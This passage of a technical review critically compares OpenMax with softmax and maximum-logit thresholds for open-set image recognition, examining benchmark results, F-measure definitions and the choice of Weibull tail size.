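| AlexNet without rejection | 28,600 | 36% |
| Softmax with best threshold | 34,900 | 44% |
| OpenMax | 38,400 | 48% |

The softmax threshold alone delivers about 65% of the improvement over the base network. OpenMax adds a real but smaller amount on top.

Much of that extra amount may come from the fooling images, which make up half of the images the system should reject. Rejecting another 23% of them would account for all 3,450 images. Bendale and Boult do not report the gain separately for each type of image, but they say OpenMax rejects fooling images much better than ordinary unknown ones. In one of their examples, switching from softmax to OpenMax lowers the probability of "hammerhead shark" from 0.98 to 0.00 for a fooling image and from 0.25 to 0.10 for a real photograph of an unknown fish. For a photograph of a subway train, an unknown class, the switch raises the probability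 of "streetcar" from 0.52 to 0.64. Bendale and Boult attribute such errors to unknown categories that are nearly the same as known ones.

The fooling images are also easy to reject, since Nguyen and colleagues designed them to raise only one class score. Bendale and Boult did not test images made to match a class's whole activation pattern. If a system's unknown inputs are mainly unfamiliar animals or vehicles, the benefit should be smaller than the combined figure suggests.

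Bendale and Boult also report an F-measure, and they define its parts unusually. They count an accepted unknown or fooling image as a false negative, where most researchers would call it a false positive. They count a wrongly classified validation image as a false positive. Exchanging the two names makes no difference to the result, because

F = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN)

treats both kinds of error alike. More important is what happens to a validation image that the system rejects. Their definition does not make clear whether this counts as an incorrect classification.

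If it does not, a method can raise its F-measure without rejecting any unknown images. With nothing rejected, AlexNet has about 28,550 true positives, 21,450 false positives and 30,000 false negatives, for an F-measure of 0.526. Rejecting 5,000 of the misclassified validation images would raise it to 0.551. Bendale and Boult observe that OpenMax often does reject images that the network misclassifies. A softmax threshold does this too, so the effect does not necessarily favour OpenMax, but it means the F-measure mixes detecting mistakes with detecting unknown classes.

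The published graph of F-measures runs only from 0.56 to 0.60, so the visible difference between OpenMax and softmax is at most 0.04. The base network's value of 0.526 would be below the bottom of the graph, although the caption equates that network with softmax at a threshold of 0. Either the graph omits part of the curve or the published counts follow a slightly different rule.

OpenMax had a much larger lead in the other comparison, with an F-measure of 0.595 against 0.407 for a 1-vs-set machine trained on AlexNet's logits. The 1-vs-set machine, introduced by Scheirer and colleagues, adds a second plane to a linear support vector machine so that a class occupies the slab between the two planes. The comparison changes the classifier as well as the rejection rule, so the gap of 0.188 does not measure the value of the Weibull fit. Softmax with a threshold, which has no Weibull fit, also scored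 far above 0.407.

### What the experiment leaves open

Bendale and Boult did not test the maximum logit score or a plain distance threshold scaled separately for each class. The second omission matters more for the argument above. Their supplement varies the tail size, the distance metric and the number of recalibrated classes, but every version keeps a Weibull fit. The result is evidence that the full method beats a softmax threshold on this test set, but it cannot show which part of the method is responsible.

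Testing only one network limits the result further. Bendale and Boult chose AlexNet because it was open and widely used, which made the experiment easy to repeat. But AlexNet mislabels 43% of the known images, and a more accurate network might separate known and unknown inputs better before any recalibration. OpenMax can also turn correct answers into errors. It rejects one image of a mushroom that softmax had identified correctly with a probability of 0.999, and changes another image's correct label from "police van" to "ambulance".

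Bendale and Boult answer the suspicion that they tuned OpenMax to the test by saying they tuned its parameters on non-test data. They recommend a grid search over the tail size, α and the probability threshold, using training images and a sample of images from outside the known classes. They left fooling images out of the threshold selection, so the strong result on those images did not come from choosing a threshold to catch them. They say the search should only set the system's general sensitivity, since no experiment can optimise a threshold for every possible unknown class.

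The reply is partly fair, but the supplement makes it less clear. According to the main text, the tail size of 20 was chosen using held-out data. The supplement justifies it with F-measure curves for validation, fooling and unknown images, the same kinds of image used in the test. Both accounts could be true if the curves only confirmed an earlier choice. OpenMax also had three settings to tune, while softmax had one, and tuning with images from outside the known classes gives it information that a system trained only on known classes would lack.

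### Generative OpenMax

Ge, Demyanov and colleagues (2017) provided early support from another group in *Generative OpenMax for Multi-Class Open Set Classification*, which extended OpenMax with artificial examples of unknown classes. They trained a generative adversarial network, in which one network produces images and another is trained to distinguish them from real ones. They mixed the codes for several known classes to produce images that belonged to none of them. They kept the images that an ordinary classifier got wrong, trained a new classifier with these as an additional "unknown" class, and applied Weibull recalibration to all the classes, including the new one.

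The tests of Generative OpenMax used handwritten digits, with six known and four unknown classes, and a collection of handwritten symbols, with 60 known and 35 unknown. Softmax's F-measure fell quickly as the number of unknown classes grew. At the best threshold, Generative OpenMax was nearly 10 percentage points more accurate on unknown inputs than ordinary OpenMax.

Both methods in that last comparison use a Weibull fit, so the gain comes from the artificial training images. Ge and colleagues also trained a softmax classifier on those images without recalibration, and it did about as well as OpenMax on the digits. Training with stand-ins for unknown classes could therefore replace the Weibull fit there, although combining the two worked best overall. Ge and colleagues repeated Bendale and Boult's ImageNet experiment and found no obvious improvement from the artificial images, which were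 often unrealistic mixtures of objects or collapsed into a single class.

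## The case for simple thresholds

The experiments that favoured OpenMax compared it with softmax on networks that later training methods have far surpassed. Vaze and colleagues argue that the quality of the network matters more than the rejection method. In their experiments, networks that classified the known classes more accurately also separated them better from unknown ones. If so, when a rejection method is published together with better training, its lead may come from the training.

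### Accuracy and rejection improve together

Their first evidence comes from a small nine-layer network trained on the usual open-set benchmarks. They trained it in the ordinary way, using the MSP as the score, and also with two versions of adversarial reciprocal point learning (ARPL). For each class, ARPL learns a point that represents everything outside the class, and it scores an input by its distance from these points. Across methods and datasets, the correlation between accuracy on the known classes and AUROC was 0.95.

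That figure mixes easy and difficult datasets. Handwritten digits are easier than small natural photographs both to classify and to separate from unknown classes, so the correlation would be high even if better training did not improve rejection. Comparisons within one dataset are more informative. When Vaze and colleagues improved the training step by step on TinyImageNet, a set of small photographs, the correlation was still 0.93. On full ImageNet, across many architectures, it was 0.88 for the hard unknown classes and 0.63 for the easy ones, so differences in accuracy account for about 77% and 40% of the variation in AUROC, respectively. Within the ResNet family, the correlation was at least 0.99 on both.

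The separate training steps show that accuracy is not the whole explanation. All the AUROC values below use the maximum logit as the score.

| Training on TinyImageNet | Accuracy (%) | AUROC (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 100 passes through the data | 64.3 | 69.6 |
| 200 passes, smoother learning-rate schedule | 77.7 | 74.8 |
| Stronger random distortion of training images | 79.8 | 76.6 |
| 600 passes | 82.5 | 78.2 |
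| Learning-rate warm-up and label smoothing | 84.2 | 83.0 |

Increasing training from 100 to 200 passes raised accuracy by 13.4 points and AUROC by 5.2. The last step raised accuracy by only 1.7 points but AUROC by 4.8, so label smoothing, which gives a little of the target probability to the wrong classes, may help rejection directly. This weakens the claim that accuracy drives rejection, but the recipe is still useful to someone who wants a better detector. The recipe needs no examples of unknown classes, since the researchers chose the distortion and smoothing settings by accuracy on held-out images of known classes.

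### Why calibration cannot explain the result

Vaze and colleagues explain the correlation through calibration. A classifier is perfectly calibrated if, for every p, the predictions it makes with confidence p are correct with probability p:

P(predicted class = true class | confidence = p) = p

Cross-entropy, the usual training loss, is lowest when the network predicts the true class probabilities, so a network that reached this minimum on unlimited data would be calibrated. One argument is that networks with lower test error are probably closer to this minimum. If low confidence indicates a new class, a more accurate network should then be better at detecting one.

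Calibration concerns only inputs like those in the training data. Suppose a network assigns a confidence of 0.9 to 1,000 images of known classes and gets 900 right. It is calibrated on those images. If it also assigns a confidence of 0.9 to 1,000 images of unknown classes, all those predictions are wrong, and its accuracy at that confidence falls to 45%. The training loss doesn't prevent this, because it includes no unknown images.

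Calibration does not guarantee a useful ranking of known images either. A network that is right 80% of the time and always reports a confidence of 0.8 is calibrated, but no threshold on that confidence can separate its correct predictions from its mistakes. The calibration argument applies especially poorly to the maximum logit, because halving every logit changes the softmax probabilities and can ruin calibration but leaves the order of the maximum logits, and so their AUROC, unchanged. The correlation is a solid observation, but the calibration argument is at best a reason to expect it when unknown images look ambiguous to the network.

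### The retrained baseline

Most of the small benchmarks in this dispute come from *Open Set Learning with Counterfactual Images* (Neal, Olson and colleagues, 2018). In MNIST (handwritten digits), SVHN (photographed house numbers) and CIFAR10 (small photographs of animals and vehicles), six of the ten classes are known and four are unknown. CIFAR+10 and CIFAR+50 have four known non-animal classes and 10 or 50 unknown animal classes from a related dataset. TinyImageNet has 20 known classes and 180 unknown. The results are averages over five random choices of classes.

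Neal and colleagues ran softmax and OpenMax on the same networks. They measured OpenMax's distances on the features just before the logits, gave every class full weight in the recalibration, and used the probability of "unknown" as the score. The table compares their results with those of Vaze and colleagues, who retrained networks for 600 epochs with learning-rate warmup and stronger image augmentation. Label smoothing helped only on TinyImageNet, so the other five results do not use it.

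| AUROC (%) | Softmax, 2018 | OpenMax, 2018 | Retrained network, MSP | Retrained network, MLS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 97.8 | 98.1 | 98.6 | 99.3 |
| SVHN | 88.6 | 89.4 | 96.0 | 97.1 |
| CIFAR10 | 67.7 | 69.5 | 90.1 | 93.6 |
| CIFAR+10 | 81.6 | 81.7 | 95.6 | 97.9 |
| CIFAR+50 | 80.5 | 79.6 | 94.0 | 96.5 |
| TinyImageNet | 57.7 | 57.6 | 82.7 | 83.0 |
| Average | 79.0 | 79.3 | 92.8 | 94.6 |

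Better training raises the average for the MSP by 13.9 points, and replacing the MSP with the maximum logit adds another 1.7. On CIFAR10, training adds 22.4 points and the logit adds 3.5. On TinyImageNet, training adds 25.0 and the logit adds 0.3.

OpenMax improved on softmax by an average of only 0.3 points on the 2018 networks. It scored higher on four benchmarks and lower on two. Its largest gain, 1.8 points on CIFAR10, is small compared with the standard deviation of about 4 points between class splits. Both methods ran on the same networks, so the difference between them may vary less across splits than either score does. Still, these results give little reason to prefer OpenMax, especially since Neal and colleagues chose the tail size that gave it the best AUROC.

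The old baseline was weak partly because of short training. According to Vaze and colleagues, the public code for the 2018 networks trains them for only 30 passes. Their plainest network, trained for 100 passes, reached 68.9 on TinyImageNet with the MSP, 11 points above the published 57.7. They used different class splits from the 2018 experiments, so small differences are unreliable, but changing the splits moves a result by only a few points, which cannot explain a gap of 25.

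Later papers kept reusing the old numbers. *C2AE* (2019), which introduced an image-reconstruction method, took its softmax and OpenMax figures from earlier work and reported gains of over 20 points on CIFAR10. *Dynamic Against Dynamic* (2024) still compared new methods with the same softmax results. It also lists OpenMax at 65.4 on CIFAR10 instead of the original 69.5, which puts OpenMax below softmax rather than slightly above it. Readers who rely on such tables would overestimate how much new methods improve on both softmax and OpenMax.

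### What this implies for OpenMax

Vaze and colleagues did not retrain OpenMax. They omit it from their main table and repeat the 2018 figures in the longer comparison in their appendix. The 94.6 for the maximum logit and the 79.3 for OpenMax come from different networks, so the gap cannot be attributed to the rejection rule alone.

They did retrain two other methods, OSRCI and ARPL with generated images. OSRCI, proposed by Neal and colleagues, generates images just outside the known classes and trains the network to recognise them as an extra class. In 2018 it beat softmax on all six benchmarks, by 0.9 to 2.4 points. The improved recipe raised its average from 80.8 to 86.6, but it then trailed the retrained MSP on all six, and by 20 points on TinyImageNet. They applied the recipe only to the final classifier and not to the image generator, so OSRCI may be able to do better. ARPL with generated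 images rose from 93.0 to 94.5, level with the maximum logit.

OpenMax had a smaller lead than OSRCI to begin with, so it would be unsurprising if that lead also disappeared. But OSRCI and the new recipe both change the training, so their benefits could overlap, whereas OpenMax is applied afterwards and would use the better features. Distances could become more useful if better training gathers each class more tightly around its mean, or less useful if it pulls unknown images into the same clusters. Only a test on the same retrained network can settle this, so the experiments of Bisgin and colleagues are stronger evidence on this point.

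Boult, who co-invented OpenMax, and his co-authors nevertheless accept the broader conclusion. In *COSTARR* (Rabinowitz, Cruz and colleagues, 2025), they write that OpenMax and a related Weibull method did not turn out much better than a good ordinary classifier. They cite the work of Vaze and colleagues as evidence, so their statement adds no new measurement.

The Semantic Shift Benchmark includes the easy and hard unknown classes of Vaze and colleagues. Besides ImageNet and birds, it covers aircraft and cars, where a hard unknown class may differ from a known one only in its model year. The maximum logit beat ARPL by about 4 to 5 points of AUROC on birds and aircraft, and trailed it by about 1 point on ImageNet. This supports the claim that an ordinary classifier is competitive with a specialised one, but the comparison again omits OpenMax.

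The ImageNet section of the benchmark also has a labelling problem. Rabinowitz and colleagues cite a finding that more than 40% of its supposedly unknown data overlaps with the known classes. A perfect detector would accept those images and be marked wrong. If 40% of the unknown images showed known classes and scored like them, a method with an AUROC of 0.95 on the genuine unknowns would get an overall AUROC of 0.4 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 0.95 = 0.77. Overlap of this size would lower the scores of good methods and shrink the differences between them.

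### Why the largest logit might be a better score

*Scaling Out-of-Distribution Detection for Real-World Settings* (Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues, 2019) proposed the maximum logit as a new baseline for networks with many classes. Many ImageNet classes look alike, so a clear photograph of a dog may fit two breeds equally well. This roughly halves the MSP but leaves the maximum logit high. A threshold on the MSP could then reject the photograph as unfamiliar, even though the network is unsure only about the breed.

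They tested this with one network trained on the 1,000 ImageNet classes and another trained on 365 types of scene. The inputs to reject were noise, computer-generated blobs, textures and photographs of scenes.

| AUROC (%) | ImageNet, MSP | ImageNet, MLS | Scenes, MSP | Scenes, MLS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 100 | 100 | 93 | 96 |
| Black-and-white noise | 89 | 98 | 89 | 93 |
| Blobs | 80 | 79 | 72 | 98 |
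| Textures | 80 | 87 | 65 | 79 |
| Scenes from other classes | 75 and 79 | 77 and 83 | 61 | 64 |

Replacing the MSP with the maximum logit raises the published averages from 85.2 to 87.2 for ImageNet and from 76.0 to 85.8 for scenes. The ImageNet gain may be somewhat larger, because the rounded MSP results average 83.8, not 85.2. About half of the improvement for the scene network comes from the blobs. On the test closest to open-set recognition, in which a scene classifier has to reject unfamiliar types of scene, the gain is 3 points. The maximum logit is a better default in these experiments, but the average gain of almost 10 points for scenes is weak evidence of how much it helps with unknown classes that resemble known ones.

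Hendrycks and colleagues also checked their explanation with a method that uses no logits. For each class, it averages the softmax outputs of images assigned to that class, and it flags a new image whose output is not close to any of these averages. An image that splits its probability between two similar breeds then looks normal if other images do the same. This method averaged 88.7 on ImageNet and 85.8 on scenes, matching or slightly beating the maximum logit. Much of the MSP's weakness on these datasets therefore seems to come from how it treats similar classes.

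Similar classes cannot explain all the results, however. On ordinary CIFAR10, whose ten classes are fairly distinct, Hendrycks and colleagues gained only 0.14 points by using logits, as their account predicts. But Vaze and colleagues gained 3.5 points with six CIFAR10 classes and just 0.3 with 20 TinyImageNet classes.

Vaze and colleagues instead emphasise the length of the feature vector. With two classes, the cross-entropy loss is log(1 + exp(−g)), where g is the logit of the correct class minus that of the other. If the network is right and g is 2, doubling the length of the feature vector doubles g and reduces the loss from 0.13 to 0.02. If it is wrong and g is −2, the same doubling raises the loss from 2.13 to 4.02. Training therefore tends to lengthen the feature vectors of clear examples and shorten those of confusing ones. If unknown images affect the network like confusing examples,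 they too will have short feature vectors and small logits.

That condition does not always hold. Rabinowitz and colleagues point out that some researchers have found longer features for unknown inputs than for known ones, and that Vaze and colleagues' own plots include known classes with shorter features than the unknown images. In one large network, Rabinowitz and colleagues compared images of a known class with the unknown images that the network most confidently assigned to that class. The mean logits were 8.96 for the known images and 8.14 for the unknown ones, too close for a threshold to separate them well.

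In the same experiments, the MSP did better than the maximum logit. Rabinowitz and colleagues tested five ImageNet networks on four sets of unknown images, and the MSP had the larger area under the OSCR curve in all 20 combinations. At a threshold chosen on validation data, it did better in 18 of the 20. Part of the reason may be that the OSCR curve counts an accepted known image only if it is classified correctly. When two classes have similar scores, the network is more likely to misclassify the image. The MSP ranks such images low, which reduces its AUROC but has little or no effect on the area under the OSCR curve. In the plainest TinyImageNet network of Vaze and colleagues, switching from the MSP to the maximum logit raised AUROC from 68.9 to 69.6 but reduced the area under the OSCR curve from 51.4 to 50.7.

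Researchers still disagree about which score is the better default. Shijo, Yoshihama and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Adaptive Top-K Logits Integration*, call the maximum logit the simplest and most powerful method, while *Revisiting Logit Distributions for Reliable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) describes a softmax score with an adjustable temperature as generally superior. Both papers find useful information in the other logits, which the maximum discards. Shijo and colleagues report that adding several more of the top logits to the score reduced the false positive rate by 6.73%. A fair test of OpenMax should therefore compare it with both simple scores.

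The two scores need no fitting after training, which is a practical advantage. Hendrycks and colleagues tried to include a Mahalanobis distance in their ImageNet comparison, but the calculation repeatedly failed numerically with 1,000 classes. The maximum logit also works when one photograph can have several correct labels. Applying softmax to a multi-label network reduced AUROC by 19.6% on a set of everyday scenes, because under softmax a higher score for one label lowers the probabilities of the others.

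### The objection from open space

Bendale and Boult argue that no thresholded softmax probability meets the formal definition of open-set recognition. The same objection applies to a threshold on logits, which also doesn't limit how far an accepted input can be from the training data. For example, if three classes have weight vectors of equal length that point 120 degrees apart, with no constant term, a threshold on the maximum logit rejects a triangle around the origin and accepts the rest of the plane. OpenMax is meant to accept only bounded regions.

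Logits can also fail to reflect distance. The small network of Vaze and colleagues has 128 features, but with six known classes it computes only six logits. At least 122 independent directions in the feature space therefore have no effect on any logit. An image could lie arbitrarily far from every class mean in one of these directions and keep the same logits. Measuring distance between features would reveal this, but the original OpenMax would not detect it because it measures distance between vectors of logits.

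Real unknown images may or may not lie in such places. One result from Vaze and colleagues is a concern for logit thresholds. A network trained on the 100 classes of CIFAR100 separated its known images from CIFAR10 photographs with an AUROC of 77.7, but from Gaussian noise, which resembles no photograph, with an AUROC of only 73.5. For a stronger network, the figures were 83.2 and 78.9. Yet the ImageNet network of Hendrycks and colleagues rejected Gaussian noise almost perfectly. Noise that looks nothing like the training images to a person may also lie close to them in feature space, in which case a distance limit would not help.

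An ablation by Rabinowitz and colleagues gives better evidence that logits leave out useful information. They scored each image by the cosine similarity between its features and the nearest class mean, ignoring the logits. This score gave a larger area under the OSCR curve than either the MSP or the maximum logit in all 12 combinations of three ImageNet networks and four sets of unknown images. For ResNet-50 with plant photographs as unknowns, the areas were 0.746 for cosine similarity, 0.720 for the MSP and 0.682 for the maximum logit. But cosine similarity does not depend on the length of the feature vector, so its accepted region is a cone that extends without limit. The improvement came from comparing features with class means and required neither a bounded region nor a Weibull fit.

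To show that the lack of a bound matters in practice, an experiment would have to measure how far the wrongly accepted images lie from the known classes. Suppose a logit threshold accepts 90% of known images and 20% of unknown ones, and the experimenter adds a distance limit for each class that excludes 1% of held-out known images. If a quarter of the accepted unknown images lie beyond these limits, the false positive rate falls from 20% to 15%. The limit is worth having only if it lowers that rate more than raising the logit threshold would, with the same number of known images rejected. The experiment should use a well-trained network and ordinary unfamiliar objects, since fooling images would show only that the bound helps against inputs designed to exploit its absence. A positive result would support using a distance limit but would not, by itself, support fitting a tail.

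## Tail size: what changing it does and how it is chosen

OpenMax derives its distance limits from the η largest training distances of each class. Bendale and Boult chose an η of 20, while Bisgin and colleagues searched a much wider range and chose values between 250 and 1,000. Both worked with ImageNet classes of at most about 1,300 training images, so the larger values include most of a class. Extreme value theory, which is used to justify the method, no longer applies when the curve is fitted to nearly a whole class.

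### How a longer tail moves the curve

Let N be the number of training images from which OpenMax computes a class's distances. If the Weibull curve follows the tail closely, the outlier probability at a distance d inside the tail is the share of the tail that lies closer to the mean than d. In terms of the whole class, this is

F(d) ≈ 1 − (N/η) × P(D > d)

where P(D > d) is the share of the class's training images that lie farther away than d. The curve reaches 0.5 at the middle of the tail, so about η/2 of the class's own training images get an outlier probability above 0.5.

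The table shows the effect for a class of 1,000 images whose distances follow a normal distribution with mean 10 and standard deviation 2.

| η | Smallest distance in the tail | Distance where F reaches 0.5 | Training images with F above 0.5 | F at distance 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 14.1 | 14.7 | 10 | 0 |
| 100 | 12.6 | 13.3 | 50 | 0 |
| 250 | 11.3 | 12.3 | 125 | 0.37 |
| 500 | 10.0 | 11.3 | 250 | 0.68 |
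| 1,000 | 3.5 | 10.0 | 500 | 0.84 |

An image at distance 12 looks normal with a tail of 20 but looks like a probable outlier with a tail of 1,000, even though 159 of the class's own training images lie farther out. New images of the class will exceed these distances at least as often as the training images do, and probably more often, because networks usually fit their training images more tightly. A longer tail therefore makes the system reject more images from both known and unknown classes.

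In a system that uses only the outlier probability, η does almost the same job as the rejection threshold. *Open-Set Fault Diagnosis in Multimode Processes via Fine-Grained Deep Feature Representation* (2025) describes such a system for industrial faults. It fits a Weibull curve to a set number of the largest distances in each class and reports an unknown fault when the resulting probability exceeds a threshold δ. By the formula above, F(d) exceeds δ when

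P(D > d) < (1 − δ) × η/N

With 1,000 training examples, a tail of 20 with a δ of 0.5 and a tail of 100 with a δ of 0.9 both put the limit at the distance that 1% of the class exceeds. Tuning both settings therefore adds little over tuning one, unless the curve fits the data badly or the classes differ in size.

In the full OpenMax, the outlier probability also determines how much of each logit moves to "unknown", so the two settings are not interchangeable. Nearly all images of a class keep their full top logit when η is 20, but distance lowers it for almost every image when η is 1,000. Thus η also controls how much weight distance gets relative to the logits.

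### The curve below the smallest tail distance

A short tail leaves most of a class's images outside the fit, and what happens to them depends on where the curve starts. Bendale and Boult describe the location t as a parameter "for shifting the data". Boult, Rudd and Gunther explain that objects in *libMR*, the library that does the fitting, record such shifts and reapply them when scoring a new value. This suggests that the library shifts the tail distances before fitting a Weibull curve that starts at zero.

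If the fit uses maximum likelihood, which chooses the parameters that make the observed distances most probable, the shift t must place the start of the curve at least slightly below the smallest tail distance. The Weibull density contains the factor (d − t)^(k − 1), which at d = t is 0 for a shape k above 1 and infinite for a shape below 1, so a data point there would break the calculation. Distances below t get an outlier probability of exactly 0, and distances between t and the smallest tail distance get small positive values.

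Widening that gap removes many of the ties discussed earlier, but it also changes the fitted shape, because the same distances then lie farther from the start of the curve. Anyone using OpenMax can check the behaviour by scoring a few distances just below the smallest one in a tail. This check is useful before comparing two implementations, since the same η could leave very different numbers of images tied.

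### Too few distances or too many

Extreme distances are rare, so a short tail gives a noisy fit. When the location is known and the sample is reasonably large, the maximum-likelihood estimate of the shape k from η distances has a standard error of about 0.78k/√η. This is 25% of k with 10 distances, 17% with 20 and 5% with 250. Estimating the location as well increases the error.

This noise in the estimated shape matters because the Weibull curve improves on simple rescaling only if the classes differ in shape, not just scale, as the comparison with class quantiles showed. If two classes both have a true shape of 4 and each is fitted to 20 distances, their estimated shapes will typically differ by about 1 by chance, so a real difference of that size would be hard to detect. With 250 distances each, the typical chance difference falls to about 0.3.

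Using more distances reduces the noise but adds images that carry little information about the edge of the class. The fitted shape then mostly reflects how typical images spread around the mean. *Why CNN Features Are not Gaussian* (2024), which measures the tails of network features, keeps only values beyond the 99th percentile and calls this a common choice in extreme value theory. For an ImageNet class, that would be 10 to 13 images.

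The theory also gives less guidance on tail size than its role in OpenMax might suggest. The theorem in the background section describes the largest of many draws, but each class supplies only one largest distance. The theoretical curve for values above a high limit is the generalised Pareto distribution. *Design loads for wave impacts* (2025), an engineering paper on maritime structures, notes that maximum-likelihood fits of that curve vary widely in small samples and depend heavily on the chosen limit. It uses a three-parameter Weibull curve instead because that is more stable.

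That supports the Weibull curve as a practical description of a tail, but the engineering paper uses it only to interpolate within the observed range. OpenMax also uses the curve beyond the farthest training image, where a good fit to the observed distances doesn't guarantee accuracy. The Weibull distributions in the theorem also have a finite upper limit, whereas the OpenMax curve starts at t and has no upper limit. How well the curve works in practice is therefore the best justification for Bendale and Boult's choice.

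Using a single mean per class also causes a problem in the tail. Bendale and Boult suggest that a baseball lying on a desk may activate different related classes from a baseball in flight. If most training photographs show the ball in flight, the ones on a desk could fill the whole tail, and the curve would describe only that smaller group. Bendale and Boult propose using several means per class as a possible way to stop OpenMax from wrongly rejecting known images. More means would leave fewer images for each tail, so the fits would be noisier.

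### The share of the class matters

A tail of 20 images is 2% of a class with 1,000 training images, but 40% of a class with 50. With the same η for every class, about 1% of the large class's training images get an outlier probability above 0.5, compared with 20% of the small one's. The system would wrongly reject images from rare known classes much more often than images from common ones, even if their distances followed the same distribution.

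*VAEMax* (2024), which adapts OpenMax to detect unknown attacks on computer networks, sets the tail size to 5% of the class, with a minimum of 10, instead of using a fixed count. The table compares this rule with a fixed tail of 20. The percentages in brackets are the share of the class with an outlier probability above 0.5.

| Training examples in the class | Fixed tail | 5% rule with minimum of 10 |
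|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 20 (1%) | 50 (2.5%) |
| 200 | 20 (5%) | 10 (2.5%) |
| 50 | 20 (20%) | 10 (10%) |
| 20 | 20 (50%) | 10 (25%) |

The rule uses the same fraction of every class with at least 200 examples. Below that size the minimum applies, so the fraction again varies with class size, though less than before. Lowering the minimum would treat small classes more equally but would leave even fewer points for the fit. With 20 examples there may be no good setting, since 5% of the class is a single distance.

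Because only correctly classified images count, the same tail size η can cover different fractions of two classes even when they have equally many training images. If the network correctly classifies 1,200 of 1,300 training images in one class and 400 of 1,300 in another, a tail of 20 is 1.7% of the first class's distances and 5% of the second's. A fixed η is then stricter with the class that the network classifies less accurately. If a paper reports η without the number of correctly classified images per class, readers cannot tell how far into each class the fit reaches.

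### Ablations with short tails

Bendale and Boult tried tail sizes of 10, 20, 25, 30, 40 and 50 on ImageNet. As the tail size grew, OpenMax rejected more of the unknown and fooling images, and it outperformed softmax at every tail size. But beyond 20, it also rejected more images of known classes, and the F-measure fell. Their graphs of the F-measure run only from 0.53 to 0.60, so the visible differences between tail sizes are small.

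The rise in rejection is by itself weak evidence of better performance, because raising the threshold on a softmax probability would also reject more unknown images, along with more known ones. The F-measure is more informative because it counts both kinds of error, and its peak at a tail size of 20 is reasonable evidence that very long tails did not suit this set-up. But the largest tail size tested was at most about 5% of a typical class, so a much longer tail might still work with other settings.

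Wang, Liu and colleagues (2021) found a smaller effect in *Deep Open Set Identification for RF Devices*. They recorded signals from six radio transmitters of the same type, trained a network to recognise five, and treated the sixth as unknown. Increasing η from 10 to 60 left accuracy on the unknown device unchanged and reduced accuracy on the known devices from 94.74% to 93.89%. They trained on half of their 7,000 samples, so a tail of 60 is at least a tenth of each class's training samples if the devices contributed equally.

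Wang and colleagues attribute the loss to the boundary of each known class moving inward as η grows, which agrees with the calculation above. Accuracy on the unknown device could stay constant if its signals were either far outside the known classes or well inside them, because a small shift of the boundary would not change how they are classified. Their printed formula repeats the misprint in Bendale and Boult's algorithm, but their system is unlikely to have used the misprinted version, because it correctly rejected about 93% of the unknown signals.

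In both studies, accuracy on known classes fell as the tail grew, but only the ImageNet experiment showed a benefit. The radio result comes from a single unknown device, so it shows that a longer tail can fail to help, but not how often.

### Tails that cover most of a class

Bisgin and colleagues tested OpenMax on the three ImageNet protocols that Palechor, Bhoumik and Günther built. For each protocol, they trained a ResNet-50, a 50-layer image network, in three ways. The first network used plain softmax training on only the known classes. The second also learned an extra "garbage" class from images of the negative classes. The third used the entropic open-set loss, which trains the network to spread its probability evenly over the known classes for negative images. All nine networks trained for 120 passes with the same optimiser and learning rate.

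They then fitted OpenMax to the features just before the logits. For each network, they tried 96 settings, combining six tail sizes (10, 100, 250, 500, 750 and 1,000) with four distance multipliers and four values of α. On validation images of known and negative classes, they summed the correct classification rates at the four false positive rates described earlier and chose the setting with the highest sum (the maximum possible is 4).

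| Selected η | Softmax | Garbage class | Entropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protocol 1 (dogs; unknown classes are not animals) | 1,000 | 1,000 | 500 |
| Protocol 2 (hunting dogs; unknown classes are other animals) | 1,000 | 750 | 500 |
| Protocol 3 (mixed classes) | 750 | 1,000 | 250 |

No selected tail is shorter than 250, and four of the nine are at the upper end of the search range. Since OpenMax leaves out misclassified images, a tail of 1,000 contains most or all of the distances in an ImageNet class. Even a tail of 250 contains roughly a fifth of them or more. These fits describe the general spread of a class, so their success is hard to credit to extreme value theory.

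The entropic network has the shortest tail in every protocol. Bisgin and colleagues see no clear trend for most of the settings, and three protocols are too few to establish one. Training with negative images may already separate the classes well enough that distance needs to affect fewer images.

Differences in set-up can explain why Bisgin and colleagues favour long tails while Bendale and Boult's best value was 20. Bisgin and colleagues multiply the training distances by 1.5 to 2.3 before fitting, which moves the curve outward and offsets the effect of a long tail. In the example class, a tail of 1,000 with a multiplier of 1.5 reaches an outlier probability of 0.5 at distance 15, close to the 14.7 for a tail of 20 with no multiplier. With the longer tail, the probability rises gradually from a distance of about 5, so distance influences many more images without causing OpenMax to reject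 half of the class.

The validation scores for protocol 1 show how much was at stake in the search.

| Training | η | Distance multiplier | α | Sum of rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 250 | 1.5 | 5 | 1.326 |
| Softmax | 500 | 1.5 | 5 | 1.408 |
| Softmax, selected | 1,000 | 2.0 | 10 | 1.582 |
| Garbage class | 250 | 1.5 | 5 | 1.299 |
| Garbage class, selected | 1,000 | 1.5 | 5 | 1.609 |
| Entropic | 100 | 1.7 | 3 | 2.200 |
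| Entropic, selected | 500 | 2.0 | 10 | 2.287 |

The first two rows differ only in η. Doubling it raised the correct classification rate from 0.211 to 0.254 at a false positive rate of 1%, and from 0.452 to 0.496 at 10%. These gains reflect better ranking, since the comparison holds the false positive rate fixed. Accuracy without rejection fell slightly, from 0.662 to 0.657, as can happen when OpenMax changes the predicted class.

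Some of the further gain arises because the sum counts missing values as zero. At η = 250 and η = 500, the softmax network did not reach a false positive rate of 0.1% at any threshold, so the term for that rate was zero. On test images of the negative classes, the selected setting reaches 0.1% with a correct classification rate of 0.11. If it did equally well on the validation images, the new term would account for nearly two thirds of the rise from 1.408 to 1.582.

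The garbage-class network shows the same effect with the other settings held constant. Its score rose slightly from 1.247 for one setting with η = 10 to 1.299 at η = 250, then rose to 1.609 at η = 1,000. The 0.1% term was again missing at η = 250. On the test images of negative classes, that term is 0.24, which would account for about three quarters of the second increase.

The likely reason is that softmax scores tie at their maximum of 1. A tail that covers most of the class gives nearly every image some outlier probability, which can lower the tied scores by different amounts, so the images can be ranked again. This is useful, but it does not require a good model of extreme distances. The maximum logit avoids these ties because it never passes through softmax.

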